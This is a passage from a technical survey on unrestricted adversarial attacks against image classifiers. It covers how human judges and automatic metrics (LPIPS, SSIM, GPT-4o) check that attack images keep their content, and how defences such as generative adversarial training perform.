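Most of the shortfall in realism comes from the generator, since the style attack lowered the score by only 3.9 points. The score of 74.7% means little without the score for genuine photographs, because a judge who calls every picture real would give every kind of image 100%. The experiment included 2,400 genuine photographs, but the paper doesn't give their score. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each generated digit beside a real one, so that guessing always scores 50%.

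Nobody asked the workers the second question. Changing the style numbers can add or remove objects, but a bedroom with different furniture is still a bedroom. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguishes men from women. They report that the faces keep their identity, but their user study included no faces. They also note that the attack gave some women more masculine features and removed some men's beards. The classifier may have been partly right about those pictures, and checking this would require a new round of human judging.

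Of the work described so far, the PerceptFace study came closest to asking the second question. Its participants had to find an altered photograph of a celebrity they knew. In most studies, participants judge categories instead, which is cheaper because any worker can do it.

### Majority or unanimity

Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers and took the majority answer. Workers could also press an "N/A" button if an image looked illegitimate or fitted no label. To check the setup, the researchers ran it on ordinary MNIST digits, where 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's label.

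A good majority score can hide a lot of individual error. Suppose that each worker independently gives the intended label with probability $q$. A majority of five confirms the image with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{5-k},$$

and all five confirm it with probability $q^5$. For $q = 0.92$, the first is 99.5% and the second is 66%. Workers who are each wrong on one digit in twelve could therefore produce a check about as good as the one on MNIST.

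An appendix to the paper charts how often the five workers agreed about the attack images. They were unanimous on somewhat more than 40% to 50% of the images, depending on the dataset, and on about 55% of the faces. These figures include images that all five gave the same unintended label, so a rule requiring unanimity would have confirmed no more images than this. The reported success rate for faces was 91.1%. If the chart covers the same images, requiring unanimity would have cut that rate to about 55% at most.

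The size of the drop depends on how many images are borderline. Take 100 images that all fool the classifier. Suppose 60 are clear, so that each worker names the intended object with probability 0.98. Another 30 are doubtful (0.7), and in the last 10 the object has mostly gone (0.2). The expected results are:

| Rule | Images confirmed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority of three | 84 |
| Majority of five | 86 |
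| All three agree | 67 |
| All five agree | 59 |

Adding judges hardly changes the result under majority voting, but it makes unanimity stricter because each extra judge might give a stray answer. Most of the difference between the rules comes from the doubtful pictures. With five judges, majority voting accepts about 25 of them and unanimity about 5. If a paper reports only "human-verified success", readers can't distinguish an attack with 86 clear pictures from one with 60.

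#### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Requiring judges to agree unanimously makes more sense when a single image decides the outcome. In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, one confident mistake on a valid image defeats a defence. Wrongly accepting an invalid image would therefore distort the result far more than it would distort an average.

If an attacker submits pictures so mangled that each of three judges has only a 20% chance of calling them a definite bird, a majority would accept 10.4% of them, and a panel that had to be unanimous would accept 0.8%. With the ten submissions a day that the rules allow, the attacker would get at least one past a majority panel on 67% of days and past a unanimous panel on 8%. Over 90 days, at least one would almost certainly get past even the unanimous panel. The 20% is invented, and probably high for judges who must also be confident that no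 colleague would disagree. But an attacker who can keep submitting is also searching for mistakes by the judges, so no voting rule is safe on its own.

In the proposed contest, a defender who found an accepted picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which would recruit more judges or decide for itself. Requiring unanimity can also wrongly favour the defender, because one careless judge is enough to reject a clear picture of a bird. The board would therefore re-examine every attack image the judges had rejected before the main prize was awarded. The organisers also planned to publish every image with each judge's answers.

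An attack succeeded if all the judges named one of the two objects and the model named the other. The model could abstain on attack images without penalty, but it had to label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. A new defence also had to withstand every attack image submitted earlier. The review board would pick promising defences every few weeks and put a small bounty on each. Half of the prize money would go to the first such defence to survive 90 days.

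Letting the classifier abstain when it is unsure lowers the count of successful attacks further. Suppose it abstained on half of the 59 images above that all five judges confirmed. About 30 successful attacks would remain, compared with 86 under majority voting against a classifier that has to answer.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up before the contest with three fixed attacks. Two change pixels without access to the model's internals, and the third rotates and shifts the picture. They expected people to beat these attacks with defences of no wider value, and wrote one themselves to show this. It adds a little random noise to each picture and rounds its scores to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary that one pixel attack tries to follow, and the rounding removes the small score changes that the other uses to find a direction. Noise and rounding don't stop the rotation attack,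 because it simply tries many positions.

The paper announces the warm-up and reports no results from it. The contest was to begin once researchers had "conclusively" beaten the fixed attacks. It was still a proposal when the paper was written. The organisers had not decided the amount of prize money and were asking for comments on the rules. The paper is therefore evidence about how to design a validity check, but not about how well any defence or attack performed.

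### Does it look edited? The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues asked people the third question on a much larger scale. They had found that many papers on unrestricted attacks included no human evaluation, and that the studies with human raters were not designed to support statistical conclusions. Their framework, SCOOTER, prescribes a full procedure for such evaluations, and they used it to test six attacks with 346 participants.

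The source images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single labelled object and no obvious editing. All the attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255. Each participant saw 50 images from a single attack and 50 real photographs in random order, along with six attention checks. Participants rated each image separately on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real").

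#### Testing for no difference

An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion needs attacked images to get about the same ratings as real ones. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it tests for a difference and can miss one if the study is too small.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too big to ignore, and asks whether the data rule this out. Let $D$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of attacked ones. With a margin of 0.2, the researchers have to reject both

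$$D < -0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad D > 0.2.$$

Each gets its own one-sided test, and the attack passes only if both tests are significant.

For example, suppose a study measures $D = 0.1$ with a standard error of 0.15. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the equivalence test also fails, because the result is compatible with a true difference above the margin of 0.2 ($p \approx 0.25$). A larger study might also measure 0.1, but with a standard error of 0.04. The ordinary test then finds a significant difference, and the equivalence test passes ($p \approx 0.006$) because the difference is reliably smaller than the margin.

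The margin came from the first three experiments. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants and recorded each group's average rating for real photographs. In the widest case these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall figure of 0.92, so changing the participants could move the average by about 0.2 in either direction. The margin is a sensible allowance for this noise, but it doesn't measure how odd a picture has to look before a guard or a moderator acts on it.

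#### No attack passed

| Attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Latent code of a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Colouring network with hints | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
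| Palettes from real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP uses a diffusion model to generate pictures that are close to the original and that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, as the small study above shows. The evidence for a difference is much stronger here, because the $p$-value for ruling out a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh study tested an attack prepared on other classifiers. The gap was 1.01, and the equivalence test failed again, though only 3.6% of that attack's images had fooled the classifier.

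The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is a better measure than the rating of the attacked images alone, because participants judged each picture against the others they saw. The real photographs came from the same collection in every study, yet their average rating fell from about 0.9 or more in four of the studies to 0.72 and 0.59 in the two with the smallest gaps. Subtler editing apparently made people doubt all the pictures, including the real ones. The hue shift looks more natural than the latent attack by raw rating, but slightly less natural by the gap.

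Some newer attacks were easier to spot than older ones. The 2018 hue shift had a smaller gap than three later, more elaborate attacks. Attacks that fooled the classifier more often also tended to be more visible, but six attacks are too few to establish a trend. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relation between an individual image's rating and the number of other classifiers it fooled.

The study made edits easier to notice than they might be elsewhere. Participants knew they were looking for edited pictures, had just read examples of typical edits, and saw an edited picture half the time. The hardened classifier may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes. The researchers suggest this as one reason some of their images looked worse than those in the original papers. They also suggest that those papers may have picked flattering examples.

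The ratings are also averages. Even with an average of −0.52, most people might call a few of the images real, and an attacker who can choose among many images needs only one of these.

#### GPT-4o and image metrics against people

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tested cheaper substitutes. They gave the same rating task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handles images and text, for at most $4.90 per attack. They also computed eight standard measures of image quality. On each measure, the best of the six attacks got five points and the worst got zero, so the highest possible total was 40.

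| Attack, least visible first | Gap in people's ratings | Images GPT-4o rated as modified | Points from the eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 29.5% | 17 |
| Latent code of a diffusion model | 1.87 | 61.4% | 11 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 1.98 | 89.1% | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 88.7% | 21 |
| Colouring network with hints | 2.59 | 90.2% | 19 |
| Palettes from real scenes | 2.72 | 94.7% | 31 |

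GPT-4o ranked the attacks much as people did, except that it reversed one near-tie, and it rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. But it missed most of the subtle editing, giving AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the editing too, and researchers can skip the human study, but they still need one if GPT-4o rates the images as real.

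The quality measures ranked the most visible attack first by a wide margin and the least visible one second from last. Most of them compare the whole set of attacked images with the whole set of real ones, so they can give a set a good score for covering the same range of subjects even if every picture has a lurid tint. The number of images may also have distorted the ranking, since the palette attack supplied about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only 241. The Fréchet distance, one of the measures, tends to be too high for small sets, and it was worst for AdvPP, at 1,865, and best for the palette attack, at 147.

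TOPIQ, the only one of the eight measures that scores each image on its own, matched human judgments somewhat better. But the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) between its scores and people's ratings of individual images was 0.46 for the hue shift and 0.27 or less for every other attack.

### Visible editing is not lost content

SCOOTER ratings measure whether people think somebody has edited a picture. The participants never said what the pictures showed, and none of the study's appendices reports a test of this. The study therefore leaves untested, for these images, the first condition in Fazlija and colleagues' own definition, that people's most common label stays the same.

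An image's rating doesn't always match how well it preserves the original content. A purple-tinted truck would get a low rating but is still plainly a truck, so all six attacks could still be useful to a pirate or a harasser despite failing. The latent attack had the second smallest gap, but the researchers describe its images as entirely new pictures that "only vaguely resemble" the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. DiffAttack sometimes badly damaged the writing in a picture, which would ruin the image for a spammer whose message is in the text.

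This leaves open why the latent attack transfers so well between classifiers. When Fazlija and colleagues gave its images to an ordinary ResNet-50, which the attack had not targeted, accuracy fell from 98.9% on the originals to 26.6%. More than half of the images fooled all four extra classifiers they tried. The remark about vague resemblance makes it more plausible that many of the pictures no longer show the labelled object, but nobody has counted how many. The researchers have published the images, so somebody could find out by asking new judges the first question.

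### How long judges look, how hard they try and what they know

The participants in SCOOTER worked at their own pace. They spent about six seconds on each picture in four of the studies and more than eight in the two with the smallest gaps. Faster participants tended to judge the pictures better, perhaps because people who found them hard took more time.

Other experiments limit the viewing time. Gaziv and colleagues showed most of their animal pictures for only a fifth of a second. Fazlija and colleagues also mention a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others on whether people misread images with norm-ball noise when their time is limited. A short exposure is the right test if the attacker has to deceive somebody who only glances, such as a driver passing a sign. But a person may misread even an untouched photograph in a fifth of a second, so judges who are establishing an image's true label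 should be able to look for as long as they need.

Motivation is a problem because a bored worker can click at random and still collect the fee. SCOOTER paid participants £2.70 for about 18 minutes and offered an optional leaderboard. Three of its six attention checks were heavily corrupted photographs that any attentive person would call modified. The other three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers paid less to anyone who failed two or more checks and discarded their ratings.

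Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 produced usable ratings. The colour-vision test excluded 17, the comprehension test 16 and the attention checks 5, and another 16 left early, never started or had technical trouble. All 128 had told the recruiting service that they were not colour-blind. Many of those who failed the colour-vision test never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests that the test excluded careless readers as well as colour-blind ones.

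Random clicking pulls both averages on SCOOTER's scale towards zero, which shrinks the gap between them and makes an attack look less visible than it is. When workers instead name what a picture shows, random clicking scatters votes over wrong labels, so valid attack images fail the check, especially if it requires a unanimous vote. Stricter filtering had little effect in SCOOTER. On the data from the three colour attacks, it changed the average rating by about 0.015 for attacked images and about 0.04 for real images.

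Judges' expertise matters most when the label is narrow. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because workers find them less ambiguous than the categories in CIFAR-10, and the bird-or-bicycle task is easier still. ImageNet's labels include many breeds and species. An ordinary worker can confirm that a recoloured goldfinch is a bird, but may not know whether it is still a goldfinch. For their pictures of cars and cats, Poursaeed and colleagues accepted any relevant ImageNet label as correct, so the classifier only had to make distinctions that the workers could check.

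Judges who can't name what a picture shows can also compare it with the original. Somebody who has never heard of a goldfinch can look at two photographs and say whether they show the same kind of bird. But seeing the pictures side by side also reveals any change of colour, so the same judges shouldn't then rate whether the attacked picture looks edited. And if the attacker needs Ana's friends to recognise her, the judges need to be people who know her, not strangers comparing photographs.

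## Checking content with automatic measures

Ana's friends can't look through thousands of attack images, so researchers often compute a proxy measure, a score that takes the place of human judgement. Fazlija and colleagues cite six papers on unrestricted attacks that used only automatic scores to assess their images, including those behind the region-by-region recolouring and the attack on a diffusion model's latent code. Each score approximates a different judgement, so a picture can do well on one and fail another.

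### What each score stands in for

| Proxy measure | What the program computes | What it approximates | A change it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern between small windows of two pictures | resemblance to the original | shifting the picture slightly |
| Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) | the difference between a network's internal responses to two pictures | resemblance to the original | a strong tint that leaves the content intact |
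| CLIP or DINO embedding | the angle between two lists of numbers | same category or scene | replacing Ana with another woman in the same pose |
| Face matcher | the angle between two face embeddings | same person | altered proportions that friends overlook |
| Text recognition | the text in the picture, for comparison with the required message | written payload | distorted letters that people can still read |
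| Vision-language model | an answer to a question put in words | whatever the question asks | subtle editing, or a slogan hidden in a scene |

SSIM and LPIPS need an original image to compare against. CLIP can also score an image against a phrase, as it did for the goldfish CAPTCHAs, so it suits content-constrained attacks that have no original.

Face matchers and text recognisers are hard to use as content checks because they do the same job as the systems under attack. If researchers attack a face recogniser and then use it to check that the picture still shows the same person, every successful attack fails the check by definition. A different recogniser helps only if it makes mistakes on different pictures. For example, any of the six recognisers in the PerceptFace study would probably have rejected most of the altered faces that people still recognised.

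### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS compares two pictures by the activations they produce in an image network, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of activations at each position.

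Let $a_l^p(x)$ be the list at position $p$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and let $n_l$ be the number of positions in that layer. The distance is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_p \big\|\, w_l \odot \big(a_l^p(x) - a_l^p(x')\big) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $w_l$ holds a weight for each entry in the list and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, take one position with two activations and weights of 1. If the first picture gives (3, 4) and the second (4, 3), scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. If the second picture had given (6, 8), the contribution would be zero, because only the proportions count.

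To compare LPIPS with human judgement, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which was closer to the original. Each measure's score was the average share of people who made the same choice as it did. People scored 73.9% against one another. Three ordinary image networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any fitting of the weights, while SSIM scored 63.1% and plain $\ell_2$ distance 63.2%. The networks' improvement over the older formulas was therefore at most about half the gap between those formulas and people.

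The gap between measures is wider when people agree. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, kept only the 12,227 comparisons on which all five people gave the same answer. LPIPS matched their answer on 92.4% of these comparisons and SSIM on 80.8%.

None of this tests whether content survives. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that meaning would influence the answers less. They ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which depends on whether one cares about colour or shape. A small patch of Ana's sleeve mostly avoids such questions, but it also doesn't show whose sleeve it is.

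Retraining a whole network on people's answers improved its agreement with people on the kinds of distortion used in training, but on the output of real image-processing programs it did worse than adjusting only the weights $w_l$. Attack images are also likely to contain kinds of change that weren't used in training.

### Using a learned distance as the action space

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS to decide which images the attacker may submit. Ideally, they would allow every change that people can't see, but no program can compute that set. Their neural perceptual threat model replaces it with

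$$A_{\text{LPIPS}}(x) = \{\, x' \;:\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a single list of the scaled activations from every layer, with each layer's activations divided by $\sqrt{n_l}$. The distance is the square root of the formula above with all the weights set to 1. The set is still a ball, but its radius limits changes in a network's activations rather than in pixels. A program can check whether an image is in the set, and researchers again give it the original's label.

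The boundary of this set has a complicated shape in pixel space, so pulling an image back inside is harder than in a norm ball. One of the two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues developed charges a penalty for leaving the set:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big).$$

$L$ rises as the classifier favours a wrong label over the right one. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with distance from it. The program tries different values of $\lambda$, since too small a value lets the search leave the set and too large a value restricts the search too much. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

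Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance matched what people notice by collecting 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs from online workers. A worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated with the share of "different" answers at $r = 0.94$, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Workers called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time, so few were guessing.

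The correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over many images, so it supports using LPIPS to compare the visibility of two attacks more than to accept or reject a single image. The workers said only whether they saw a difference, so the study supports LPIPS as a stand-in for the indistinguishable set. Laidlaw and colleagues' model excludes attacks that add a visible patch, even when the patch leaves the true class unchanged. A boxing match cropped by a pirate would fall outside the model for the same reason.

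### Is the check circular?

Gilmer and colleagues point out that some of the best proxies for content similarity are deep networks, which are also what researchers want to test for robustness. If an attacker can mislead the network under test, the network that checks the content may be wrong as well.

How much this matters depends partly on whether good measures have to be neural networks. Measures of resemblance don't. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) describes a measure that fits a linear prediction to each picture, with no neural network and no prior training. Category and identity are harder to check, because a program can't confirm that a picture shows a goldfish without some model of what goldfish look like, and in practice that model is a trained network. So the argument is strongest for category and identity,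 the judgements that content-preserving and content-constrained attacks need most.

The reliability of these checks also depends on whether the measures are easy to fool. Ghildyal and Liu took comparisons in which a measure matched people's judgment of which of two distorted pictures was closer to the original. They then altered the closer picture until the measure rated the other one as closer. One attack could change every pixel value by up to about 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and another could change only one pixel.

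| Measure | Uses a network | Agreed with people before the attack | Judgements flipped by small changes everywhere | Judgements flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ distance | no | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | no | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | yes | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | yes | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS was easy to flip, but so was SSIM, which is a fixed formula. DISTS, which uses a network, held up best against small changes everywhere. So the weakness isn't limited to measures that use networks. Gilmer and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it, and this describes the results better than circularity does.

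These attacks made similar pictures score as different, which would lead a researcher to discard valid images. Accepting a picture that has lost its content is more damaging because it inflates the attack's success rate. Measures can fail this way too. Kazempourradi and colleagues used faint changes to make unrelated pictures match registered ones.

Finally, the attack images have to fool the measure as well as the classifier. An attack that searches only for classifier errors isn't designed to fool the measure, though it may do so by accident. Ghildyal and Liu tested how often errors carry over from one measure to another by warping pictures slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then adding small pixel changes. In the strongest version, the same pictures flipped 43% of correct judgements by the most similar measure, LPIPS with a different network (VGG), compared with 26% by SSIM and 12% by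 $\ell_2$ distance.

So a separate measure, computed after the attack, still provides evidence. The objection is much stronger when the measure is part of the attack's formula, as LPIPS is in the attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, because a low score is then partly a result of the attack being designed to keep it low.

### Combining judges and making them robust

Whether combining several networks makes a similarity measure harder to fool depends on how they are combined. DreamSim joins the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (a version of CLIP) into one vector per picture and measures the angle between two such vectors. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested it on pictures for which people had said which of two variations was more similar to a reference picture. The attack altered only the reference picture, within an $\ell_2$ budget. The table shows how often each measure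 still matched people's choices.

| Measure | No attack | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% |

DreamSim was the most accurate measure without an attack, but under attack its accuracy fell faster than that of DINO, one of the networks it combines. This is probably because a large change in CLIP's part of DreamSim's list shifts the whole list. If each network had to accept a picture separately, an attacker would have to fool all of them to get an invalid picture accepted, but a single mistaken network could reject a valid one.

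Randomising the input gave no clear protection either. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many randomly transformed copies of the pictures. In the transfer test by Ghildyal and Liu, the strongest attack flipped 33% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements.

LipSim, the last row of the table, limits how fast its distance can change. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, using layers that can never enlarge the difference between two inputs. Under a condition that held for all their test pictures, they prove that

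$$|d(x+\delta,\, r) - d(x,\, r)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

for any picture $x$, change $\delta$ and comparison picture $r$. This robustness cost about ten points of agreement with people when there was no attack. The proof also guarantees less than the attack results suggest. At a budget of about 0.42, it guarantees the correct choice in only 11.2% of comparisons for the version with the same unattacked score as in the table. *R-LPIPS* (2023), by several of the same researchers, instead applies adversarial training to LPIPS, which offers no such proof.

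A robust distance helps against faint noise designed to fool the measure, but it does little against the large changes that content-preserving attackers make. LipSim's distance is at most 2, so the inequality guarantees nothing once the change has an $\ell_2$ size of 2 or more. In a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by just 1% of its range gives a size of 3.9, and a purple tint gives a far larger one.

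### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model is the most flexible of these measures, because researchers can ask it any question they put to people, such as whether the picture still shows a goldfish or whether Ana's card still offers half-price trainers. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that its answers need checking.

The two AI systems in *VL-Dedup* disagreed on half of the strongly edited photographs that at least one of them flagged as missing their subject. GPT-4o missed much of the subtlest editing in the SCOOTER study. If a judge overlooked hidden slogans as often as the models in *Hate in Plain Sight* did, it would discard about nine in ten valid images in a test of the content troll's attack.

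Vision-language models may also share parts with the systems they judge. Some process pictures with CLIP's image network. Small changes to pictures easily misled that network in the test by Ghazanfari and colleagues. An attack on CLIP might therefore affect the judge's answer too, even if its written explanation sounds sensible.

### When most candidates are invalid

Even when a judge is accurate, most of the images it accepts can have changed content. In a hypothetical example, an attack produces 1,000 images that fool the classifier, but only 50 keep their content. The judge accepts 95% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950, which is about 48 images that keep their content and 95 that don't.

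| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Content kept | 50 | 47.5 |
| Content lost | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142.5 |

The judge accepts about 142 images, but only a third of them are valid, so a paper that reported 142 successful attacks would overstate the number threefold. If 500 of the candidates had kept their content, the same judge would have accepted 525, and 90% of those would have been valid. To estimate how many accepted images are valid, we therefore need to know how often the attack destroys the content as well as the judge's error rates.

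A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total. If all 1,000 candidates were invalid, the judge would accept 100, and replacing an invalid image with a valid one raises the expected number accepted by 0.85. The estimate is therefore $(142.5 - 100)/0.85 = 50$ valid images. This corrects the count but doesn't identify the valid images. To find them, people can check the 142 accepted images instead of all 1,000, though they will miss two or three valid ones that the judge rejected.

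A second judge with the same error rates would improve the collection if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Both would accept about 45 valid images and 9.5 invalid ones, so 83% of the images they both accepted would be valid. But if the second judge accepted half of the invalid images that had fooled the first, only 49% would be valid.

All these calculations assume that the attack ignores the judge. Suppose instead that the program makes ten variants of each candidate and keeps the first one the judge accepts. If the judge's errors on the variants are independent, an invalid candidate now gets through with probability

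$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

About 619 invalid candidates pass, along with practically all 50 valid ones, so only 7.5% of the accepted images are valid. This share is low because the program has searched for the judge's mistakes, although the judge is no less accurate on any single picture. The earlier correction would now give an estimate of about 669 valid images instead of 50.

A search that uses the judge's gradients can find such mistakes more directly than trying ten random variants. It may also be more likely to produce them than valid images, because removing the goldfish is an easy way to fool a goldfish classifier and only the judge's score penalizes it. Researchers can still use a measure to guide the search if they do the final check with something the search didn't use. Song and colleagues did this with their generated faces, using an auxiliary classifier during the search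 and paid workers to check the results.

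## What a defence would have to cover

A defender has to prepare for attack images that nobody has made yet, and needs some description of them to train or test on. A formula describes a norm ball, but the content-preserving set $A_{\text{pres}}(x)$ doesn't have one. Gilmer and colleagues know of no obvious function that decides whether a change preserves content. Researchers have therefore trained on changes a program can generate, tested on kinds of change they kept out of training, proved robustness to a few simple changes, or let the classifier decline to answer.

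### Training on chosen changes

Adversarial training works with any change that a program can search. The designers pick a transformation $T$ with settings $\theta$ in a range $\Theta$, and look for the network parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\theta\in\Theta} L_w\big(T(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The maximum is the attack on each training image, which the program repeats as the network changes.

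This helps a lot against the change used in training and usually much less against others. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, compared several defences on photographs of ten types of scene. Two of the defences aim for breadth. Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, searches the set of pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Generative adversarial training, the researchers' own method, uses their earlier attack on StyleGAN:

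1. The generator draws a picture.
2. The program adjusts the style or noise numbers in a few neighbouring layers, pushing the classifier towards the label it considers least likely.
3. It keeps the picture only if the classifier errs within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic results.
4. The classifier trains on equal numbers of these pictures and ordinary ones.

Nobody checks the training pictures individually. The method assumes that so few steps won't turn a bedroom into a kitchen, and the workers' votes on such images largely support this assumption.

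The table shows each classifier's accuracy under five attacks.

| Trained on | No attack | Generated pictures | Pixel noise | Warping | Recolouring | LPIPS-limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Warping | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| LPIPS-limited changes | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
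| Generated pictures | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |

The three narrow defences fail against almost every attack they didn't train on, though training on pixel noise gives some protection against recolouring. The two broad defences transfer much better. On the three attacks that neither of them trained on, generative training averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. The paper's own averages, 42.1% and 36.5%, make the gap look wider because each leaves out a different attack. The clearer advantage of generative training is that it didn't lower ordinary accuracy below the 88.9% of an undefended classifier.

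These averages overstate the robustness of both methods if the attacker can choose among attacks. An attacker who tries all five on each picture and submits whichever works reduces accuracy to at most 28.9% for generative training and at most 18.3% for perceptual training.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on the kind of generated digits that Song and colleagues used as attacks. Its accuracy on such digits rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.5% to 98.2%. Training on generated images can therefore help against content-constrained attacks too, but it covers only images the generator can produce, and a spammer can use a layout that none of the defender's generators has ever produced.

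#### Why not train on everything?

Different kinds of change can interfere with one another in training. Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain this in *TaFD* through the gradient of the loss. For very small changes, the damage from pixel noise grows with the gradient's total length, while the damage from colour changes grows only with the part of the gradient that points along colour directions. A classifier can therefore avoid the latter by ignoring colour. But if it had used colour to tell the classes apart, it must then respond more strongly to the remaining evidence, which can make it more vulnerable to pixel noise.

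Suppose images vary in only two directions, colour and texture, and the useful signal is (0.8, 0.6). The classifier needs a gradient whose dot product with this signal is at least 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. If the colour entry has to be zero, the texture entry must be at least $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$, so pixel noise of the same size can change the classifier's output by up to two-thirds more.

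This argument doesn't strictly cover real colour attacks, which make large changes, but measurements on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred labels, fit it. Of two existing methods, RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under pixel noise and 2.9% under a colour attack, while MNG kept 4.7% and 30.3%. Xie and colleagues got 13.6% and 37.4%. Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail and colour attacks alter broad areas, so their system predicts the kind of attack and sends the picture to a part of the network trained for it. This is a better balance, but accuracy is still at most 13.6% against an attacker who can choose either attack.

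Even the size of a change can matter. Hou and Liu (2026) say in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* that robust classifiers often overfit to one attack budget. They propose a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts itself. They also report good results when the stated budget is wrong, which matters because a defender won't know a real attacker's budget.

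### Keeping some changes back for testing

If defences fit the changes they are trained on, a fair test has to use different ones. Gilmer and colleagues propose that researchers agree on families of changes that preserve content, train on some of them and keep the rest for testing. The families kept for testing represent changes that a real attacker might think of but the defender didn't. For example, a defender might train on rotated handwritten digits and test on digits with a line drawn across them.

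They consider such tests more reliable than attempts to measure worst-case robustness, where a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of altered pictures only requires counting the correct answers. But a low error rate on random changes doesn't mean that errors are hard for an attacker to find. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others found that an attacker could reliably produce errors even when the classifier's test error was below one in a hundred million.

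*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, scores classifiers on eight attacks that defenders may not use in training. One overlays rings like wood grain, another adds snowflakes and a third covers the picture with coloured polygons. Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging values. The researchers also ran a human study to check that the attacks preserve content at the strength used for scoring.

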